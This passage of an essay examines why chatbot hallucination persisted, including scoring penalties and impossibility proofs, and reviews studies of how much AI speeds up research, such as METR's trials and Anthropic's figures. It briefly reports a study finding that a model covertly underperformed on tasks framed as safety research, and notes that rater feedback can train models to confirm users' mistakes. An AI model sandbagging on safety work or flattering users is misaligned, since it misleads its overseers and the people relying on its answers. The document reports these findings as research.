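Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers to remove the reward for guessing. The tester picks a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, since its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

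Applied to OpenAI's two small models, the rule reverses their order:

| Points lost per mistake | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The scores are per 100 questions. Both models score below zero once each mistake loses a point, so either would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Test designers have long used penalties for wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis' index for AA-Omniscience is the same rule with t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question itself, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. They would also add penalties to the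 popular tests of coding, mathematics and science, since a separate test of hallucination has little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

### What a fix costs

The Nature version includes an experiment that helps to separate the four causes. Kalai and colleagues took a simple remedy and applied it to four leading models from late 2025 and earlier. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and didn't mention any penalty. The published scores imply these results per 100 questions:

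| Model | Right, without and with the remedy | Wrong, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 |

The remedy removed between a third and about two-thirds of the wrong answers, so scientific difficulty can't fully explain why the flaw persists. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have rejected it.

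Users might also reject the fix if they value the lost answers highly enough. It removed 7 of GPT-5's right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the worst tradeoff of the four, the threshold is about a half. Most people who use a chatbot for facts would probably accept either tradeoff, which suggests that the accuracy rankings discourage a fix users would want.

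However, the remedy also makes answers slower and more expensive because it runs the model three times for each question. Tim Sanders, a software executive and Harvard Business School fellow, told Axios, "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Some users also value invention. Orlick, the president of the writing-tool company Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" for marketing customers in an interview that Fortune (2023) published. In Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, Daphne Ippolito, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, notes that one person may want a creative answer where another wants a factual one.

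Human feedback can also reward the flaw. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes how developers train models on the judgements of human raters, who tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained this way may learn to confirm a user's mistake instead of correcting it. Changing how factual tests are scored wouldn't remove this incentive.

Some hard scientific problems also remain. In the experiment, the four models abstained more often when told that a mistake would lose them 3 or 9 points, but without the remedy all four still scored below zero. The penalty gave them a reason to abstain, but they misjudged when to do so. Comparing repeated answers helps only partly. Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind, who helped develop a more elaborate version of the method, told Communications of the ACM that it doesn't detect mistakes a model makes every time.

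By comparison, neglect explains little of why hallucination persists. Researchers have published so many remedies that there are several surveys of them. But the tests that would show a remedy's benefit have received less attention. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which found that hallucination tests had not come into wide use.

### Replies, and what the laboratories changed

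One difficulty for the incentive explanation is that companies should be able to profit from making chatbots more honest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that there is an enormous market for the first company whose chatbot doesn't make things up when it lacks the answer, yet the industry had managed only a moderate reduction in three years. If the market is that large, it should matter more to companies than a few points on a leaderboard. But a buyer can compare accuracy scores in a minute, while a false statement may take weeks to notice. Companies may therefore compete on the scores even though their customers would be better off with fewer mistakes.

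Another objection is that the diagnosis is convenient for OpenAI. Three of its four authors worked there, and it puts much of the blame on tests that other people designed, though OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers decide whether to train their models for those tests and whether to choose between models by accuracy alone, so their own choices are part of the incentive problem.

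Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A test that states the penalty for wrong answers shows whether a model can adjust its caution, but it is less like everyday use than a test that leaves the penalty out.

Laboratories have changed some of what they measure. By December 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. In 2026 Anthropic reported a "net score", right answers minus wrong ones, for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Kalai and colleagues, Google still used plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025.

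OpenAI's own products are the most telling case. The company published the diagnosis and a proposed remedy in September 2025, yet GPT-5.5 still usually guessed on AA-Omniscience the following April when it didn't know the answer. OpenAI already knew how to train a model to abstain, since GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of its SimpleQA questions in 2025, though the company may have tried to improve GPT-5.5 and failed. Faster research alone would not necessarily have made GPT-5.5 more cautious.

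The incentive explanation also predicts that hallucination should fall once prominent tests penalize wrong answers. The steep fall in hallucination on AA-Omniscience, which has penalized them from the start, fits that prediction, although better research could also have caused it. The evidence suggests that hallucination persisted only partly because researchers didn't know how to fix it. Incentives and costs probably explain much of why it persisted up to 2025. The hardest remaining research problem is to make models better at estimating whether their answers are correct.

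### The view that hallucination is built in

Many critics think the problem is more fundamental than incentives. Bender, the linguist who called hallucination unfixable, argued in 2023 that language models always make things up, so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, told Communications of the ACM that hallucinations are "a feature rather than a bug", because models have an incentive to produce plausible rather than factual text.

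This is a fair description of pretraining, which rewards likely words whether or not they are true. It is less convincing about the finished product, since post-training can reward truth and abstention directly. Bender also predicted, largely correctly, that tuning would make models right more often and leave errors in obscure places where readers would struggle to notice them.

Several mathematical results seem to support the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if it ever gives anything else. They then use a technique called diagonalisation:

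1. List all the language models in one column, including every stage of their training, and list all possible questions in a row.
2. Look at model 1's answer to question 1, and define the correct answer to question 1 as something different.
3. Do the same for model 2 and question 2, model 3 and question 3, and so on.

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. A small change makes each model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of all the first n models, then model 7 is wrong on question 7 and on every question after it.

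Later work extends the idea. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) stresses that the result holds for any design and training method, and that a second language model can't catch all of the first one's errors because the same proof applies to it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different proof and reviews older ones. One of the older proofs shows that a perfect hallucination detector would also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

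The proofs are sound, but they establish less than their titles suggest. Diagonalisation applies to every computer program, including a library catalogue. It also relies on "correct answers" that somebody constructed to defeat the models, and real-world facts don't arise that way.

The proofs also don't limit how rare hallucinations can become. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but people hardly ever ask one. They prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The need for enough data is a serious restriction,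 though. There is too little data about a fact that appears once in an obituary, or nowhere at all, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that hallucinations about obscure facts will become rare.

For those, a model can abstain, and the proofs don't rule that out either. In Xu and colleagues' imagined world, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task, using the example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate. In ordinary usage, a refusal isn't a false statement. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates in the ordinary sense. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor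 chatbot, but it shows that the difficulty is avoiding falsehoods while remaining useful.

A model can also look things up, and the proofs don't rule out its finding an answer that a reliable source contains. But a model that finds nothing may still gain by guessing, and a search engine won't help it count letters.

The built-in view is therefore right that some errors will always remain, but the impossibility proofs don't establish how many, or how quickly the rest can be removed. A critic needs a claim about that pace to use hallucination as evidence about research speed.

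### A flaw that people had merely neglected

Some flaws survive only because nobody has time to fix them. According to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes to the company's software in April 2026, which reduced one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another.) The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

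Known methods could fix the errors, users lost nothing, and no leaderboard rewarded the company for leaving them in. By the test, the errors clearly persisted because fixing other people's bugs is slow and tedious, and each one requires an engineer to learn unfamiliar code. Anthropic lists the job under work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, a category that includes "long-deferred cleanup".

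Doing four years of work in a month would be a labour uplift of about 48 on this task, but that figure is a poor guide to AI research as a whole. It rests on one engineer's estimate, and Anthropic chose the example to show how much Claude helps. The work was also probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, since nobody had done it earlier. Cheap labour makes the most visible difference to jobs like this, which are plentiful, well understood and low priority. Someone who looked only at API errors would therefore overestimate how much AI accelerates research, while someone who looked only at hallucination could underestimate it.

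How much AI accelerates research may also depend on the purpose of the work. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

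## Reading the studies of how much AI speeds up the work

Studies of how much AI speeds up work report very different results, which can all be right because they cover different people doing different work with different tools. In one study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In another, developers who could use AI finished 26% more tasks. Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to.

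Before comparing two studies, it helps to ask whom the researchers measured, what tasks those people did, which AI tools they had, and what the researchers compared them with. Readers can easily overlook the comparison, which may be with people who have no AI, people who have an older AI tool, or the same people two years earlier.

Researchers also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity, although a typical study used only five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple, universal claim.

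### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. METR recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects and had contributed to them for five years on average. It paid them $150 an hour.

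Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the AI-assisted work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

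The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

The developers forecast reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI, even after hours of practice with the tools. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

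Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average, and the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Time spent checking is one way models' mistakes can slow down the research that might fix them.

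Several of these explanations wouldn't apply to someone starting a new program or working in unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments had found large time savings on such work. In one that Becker and colleagues describe, developers with AI wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. That task is small and self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

The trial was careful, but it tested tools from early 2025 and ended about four months before the faster pace at Anthropic began. A sceptic can use it to show that people overestimate AI's help, but not that AI wasn't helping a year later.

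### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can write and run code on their own. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

The table gives the change in task time when AI was allowed, with 95% intervals, and the labour uplift that change implies. For example, a task that takes 18% less time implies an uplift of 1/0.82, or 1.22.

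| Group | Change in time | Implied labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Taken at face value, these results are weak evidence of a modest speed-up. Both newer intervals include the possibility of no change, and the interval for returning developers overlaps slightly with the first trial's.

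METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Participants had to do about half of their work without AI, and a growing share of developers refused. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

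A trial can considerably understate the labour uplift from AI if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so all ten would take 29 hours with AI instead of 40, an uplift of 1.38. If the developer withholds those three tasks, even a perfectly run trial of the other seven will measure an uplift of only 1.05.

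METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Time was also hard to measure because developers who used agents often did something else while the agent worked.

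The size of the error is hard to estimate. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25.

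TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up, but its result could still be too low. A task that AI shortens from twenty hours to two may be unlike anything left in the sample, and reweighting the remaining tasks can't make up for its absence. But METR notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. At most, the follow-up supports the conclusion that AI was probably speeding up experienced open-source developers by early 2026, but it gives little idea of how much.

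### A trial in which everybody has AI

A study can stop participants from withholding tasks by giving them all the same one. METR did this in a pilot from November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

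People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. But this design doesn't measure the labour uplift from AI as a whole. Fable 5 would give an uplift of about 2.7 on this task if Opus 4.6 gave 1.5, but 1.8 if Opus 4.6 gave none.

The pilot also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind of work that suits current models best. Still, a gain of this size between two 2026 models suggests that results from 2025 go out of date quickly.

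### Experiments inside companies

Companies can study far more people than METR can pay. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave randomly selected developers an AI tool that suggests how to complete the code they are typing.

Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so the estimate is very uncertain even with thousands of developers. Cui and colleagues also found that less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, so the average may not apply to AI laboratories, which employ many highly experienced people. The tool also did much less than an agent does, so the results are weak evidence about the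 uplift from AI in late 2026.

A company experiment of this kind usually counts *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. A colleague reviews each change and merges it if it is good enough. Becker and colleagues point out the weakness of such measures. If AI leads developers to split one large change into three small ones, the count triples although they have done no more work.

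*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as they began to use Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar tool owned by Microsoft. Engineers who started using either tool in early January merged about 24% more pull requests than expected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

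The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so this wasn't a randomised trial. To estimate what the users would have merged without them, Murphy-Hill and colleagues built a statistical prediction from engineers who never used either tool. They tested the method by pretending that the tools had arrived in October 2025, and correctly found almost no effect. This makes a false result less likely but doesn't rule one out. The early users might, for example, have happened to join busier projects in January.

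The gain did not fade over the four months, so it probably reflected more than enthusiasm for a new tool. Engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks without them. Cause and effect are harder to separate in this comparison, since an engineer with a week full of easy coding tasks will both use the agents more and merge more changes.

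The 24% figure measures what agents added for engineers who already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so it isn't the total effect of AI at Microsoft. If the older assistant had given an uplift of 1.26, as the code-completion tool did on the measure that Cui and colleagues used, the two together would give about 1.56. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study.

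### Asking people about speed and value

The company studies put labour uplift well below 2, but many people who use the tools every day believe it is higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

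The two answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. Imagine a researcher who uses AI to build a website in four hours of a 40-hour week. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours. If AI has no effect on the other 36 hours of work, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without it, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would never have spent three weeks on a website, and the research itself has gone no faster.

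Value is the better measure for AI-accelerated research, because a laboratory's models may improve only a little sooner even if its researchers build many more charts and internal tools.

The respondents thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. In METR's trial, from the same period as the first estimate, developers believed that AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If the respondents were overestimating by the same factor in March 2026, the real figure for that month would be about 1.3 instead of 2. This correction is rough because it applies one group's error to a different group using better tools.

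METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and adjust for it, although they may also adjust too much. Seven respondents answered ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

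Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

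METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on labour uplift because they cover only the tasks for which people chose to use AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5. People also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In eight pull requests by one staff member that METR examined, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

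The same records suggest that METR's trials could have missed an important gain from running several agents at once. The person with the largest time savings kept more than two agents running on average, while the trials measured tasks one at a time. A developer who directs one agent while waiting for another may finish each task no sooner but complete twice as many in a day. The extra tasks may not be worth as much, however.

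### Anthropic's three figures

The largest published numbers come from Anthropic, whose staff do the work that the argument from slow fixes concerns. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The comparison includes no group of engineers working without AI, so other changes at the company over that period could explain some of the increase.

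Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A model can write a long program where a person would write a short one, and some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to inflate the number. The figure is still compatible with a large uplift. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 post for METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions it implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers.

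The second figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, as they would without AI. Anthropic asked respondents to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That instruction should exclude the researcher's website, although people may still have counted extra tasks within a project.

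Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than four, partly because METR found that developers overestimate it. Dividing four by 1.5, as before, would give about 2.7. That would still be much higher than the company experiments found, but Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and more practice using it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published that May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its limited choice of answers, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but on the basis of other evidence.

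Anthropic used that survey to argue that its model could not do too much, and METR objected that such a survey is little use as evidence in either direction. The March poll had a far larger sample than Anthropic's earlier surveys, which had fewer than 20 respondents each. But it still asked people to imagine working without AI, which is the judgement that the developers in METR's study got wrong. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on workers' views of their own output.

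The third figure is the most dramatic and the easiest to misread. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

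The 52 is a program's speed-up, not a labour uplift. It also depends heavily on how inefficient the program was at the start. A program that spends 98% of its time on unnecessary work can become 50 times as fast once that work is removed, while one that experts have tuned for years may have little left to remove. For this reason, Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up in real training. The useful part is the comparison on identical code, where Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it within a year.

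### What faster tasks leave out

Nearly all of these studies measure the speed or number of tasks. A product or a research result takes many tasks, and AI helps with some more than others. Mert Demirer, one of the economists behind the three company experiments, later studied what happens to the extra code, working with Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but developers with the tools started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* More apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

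Counting only coding activity would have given an uplift of up to 2.8, while counting releases would have given 1.3. The choice of measure may partly explain why Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is larger than the gains elsewhere.

One reason for the loss is that people have to check what AI writes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck there too as the amount of code has grown. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well.

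A trial of coding tasks also leaves out other steps of AI research, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. A researcher trying to make a model better at judging its own confidence might write the test code in an hour instead of a day, then wait as long as before for the model to train. Progress speed-up depends on how much of the labour uplift remains after these steps are included, which METR addressed more directly in its assessment of Anthropic.

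Task studies can also miss gains. A measure of how quickly people finish their own tasks won't include experiments that an agent runs unsupervised overnight. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, two researchers worked for about a week on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. A team of Claude agents then closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so there was no person whose labour uplift could be measured.

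## Converting faster work into faster progress

How much a given labour uplift speeds up a laboratory's progress depends on how much of the work AI helps with, how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, and how hard it is to tell whether a result is right.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

The simplest conversion is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to describe machines with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

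1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project is about 1.6 times faster (100/64). Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.7.

Making AI faster at tasks it already does therefore helps much less than extending it to new ones. If the tenfold speed-up covered 80% of the work instead of 40%, the project would take 28 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference in AI research. In its model, more efficient AI does more research with the same computing power, while more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

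That share seems to be shrinking at Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tested models on choosing what to try next, the part of research that people often say AI can't do. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every example, the test shows only that Claude's judgement is improving, not that it is better than researchers'.

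Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When coding becomes faster, they can do more of it, for example by building and testing five ideas instead of arguing for a week about which one to build. The gain then depends on how well one kind of input can substitute for another.

### Computing power for experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2% more computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bakers and ovens, so extra bakers are of little use in a bakery with one oven. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments.

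A production function with constant elasticity of substitution turns this into a forecast. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, including the labour that AI supplies. Both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches R = √(K × L), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The table shows what happens to research output when labour rises and computing power stays the same:

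| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the output. However many AI researchers the laboratory adds, its output can at most double. At higher elasticities there is no ceiling, but a tenfold labour uplift still produces much less than ten times the research. The elasticity also matters far more at a hundredfold uplift than at a tenfold one, so people who roughly agree about the present can disagree completely about an intelligence explosion.

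AI labour also uses computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so K falls as L rises unless the laboratory buys more chips.

### The dispute over the elasticity

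Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and they measured how much more of it the laboratories used per employee in response. They got an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

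They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that a laboratory learns little from an experiment unless it is nearly as large as the biggest models of the day. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing needed to train a leading model. Computation got cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that the cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as firms do when they can't replace an expensive input with a cheaper one. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

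The same 27 observations therefore support two opposite conclusions, that the computing bottleneck is easy to avoid and that it is unavoidable. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the data are also weak. They had no figures for most laboratories' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio may not be right for OpenAI either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in the same year about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may separate experiments from training differently.

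The newer paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that a laboratory could settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Which estimate is more accurate probably depends on the kind of research. A programmer can find a bug in training code using a small model, but a method that makes a small model more truthful may not work on a large one. The second estimate would then be more accurate for some of the research that matters most for reducing hallucination.

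### From merged code to labour uplift

In one of METR's *Notes*, Kwa makes an estimate from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code by applying the same kind of function to a researcher's working day. The two inputs are coding and everything else a researcher does, such as reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

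If the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. Other values hardly change it:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When extra code is of little use by itself, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would spend the saved time on other work. When code can replace other work, they would shift time into coding, so a smaller speedup would explain the eightfold rise. These two effects almost cancel, so Kwa's result is much less sensitive to the elasticity than a forecast would be. The eightfold rise also rules out the strictest version of Amdahl's law, in which every project needs a fixed ratio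 of code to other work. Under that version, researchers who spent half their time on other work could at most double their code output, even if coding took no time.

The weak point is the eightfold rise in lines of code. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, roughly the middle of a very uncertain estimate from METR's 2025 trial, real code output rose 4.4-fold and the uplift drops to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspected that much of the new code was also nearly worthless and that real output had risen only about 2.5-fold, which would reduce the uplift to 1.6. But Kwa left out AI's help with work other than coding, which certainly exists and would raise the uplift. His own central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5.

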